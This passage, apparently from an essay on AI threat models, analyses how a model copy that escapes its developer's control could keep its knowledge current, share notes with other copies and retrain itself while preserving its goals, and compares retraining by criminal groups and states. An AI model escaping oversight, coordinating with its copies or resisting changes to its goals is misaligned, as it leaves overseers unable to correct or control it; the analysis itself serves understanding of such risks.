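A copy that escapes its developer's control keeps the weights it had when it left. It does not receive the developer's later improvements, and its knowledge slowly becomes outdated. Suppose that each fact it relies on, such as a flaw in a common program, stays true for 180 days on average and changes at a random time. After 60 days, 72% of these facts would still be true, and after a year, 13% would be.

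The copy could replace some of this knowledge by reading current documents and observing the results of its actions. It could also save notes and exchange them with other copies. These methods might be enough to keep it running on a few neglected computers, but they would be less reliable against defenders who studied the copies and changed their defenses in response. If Byrnes is right about the limits of fixed weights, the copy could not gain truly new concepts by reading, however much it read.

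The copy could also try to train itself. Training a small adapter would take much less computing power than training all the weights, but the copy would still need suitable hardware, useful data and a way to tell whether the update had worked. A bad update could damage skills that it needs, and without a developer's tests it might not find out in time. An agent that wanted to preserve its goals would also have reason to be cautious, because training might change them.

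An escaped copy may never be retrained, so premise 4 is more plausible for it than for almost any other agent. Whether the skeptic's conclusion follows depends mostly on premise 3 and on how much the copies can help one another.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a developer can't repair a weakness in an open-weight model after release, because it no longer hosts the weights. A criminal or a state that has the weights can train them further, but may not need to. The institute reports that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, so a criminal who waits can download a better model that someone else has paid to train.

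| Who runs the model | Who can retrain it | Likely source of lessons |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of the developer | The developer, which can also cut off access | Records from many users |
| A criminal group with an open-weight model | The group, or the developer of the next open model | The group's own operations and public data |
| A state with an open-weight model or its own | The state | Military operations, exercises and simulators |
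| A copy outside its developer's control | Only the copy or people who help it, if they can get the hardware | Its own notes and those of other copies |

Criminals usually have far less data than a large developer, but scam organizations may be an exception. They could train a model on thousands of long conversations, and they know which ones ended in a payment. Gressel and colleagues found that these organizations already employ AI specialists. They had not automated more of the work mainly because forced labor was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models.

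A state at war can have even more training data. It can record thousands of flights, reproduce the enemy's jamming on a test range and send new weights to every drone before the next mission. It can also order its factories to build hardware for problems that software can't solve. If it does this within a week, it will still lose some missions because individual drones learn slowly, but this may have little effect on the larger campaign.
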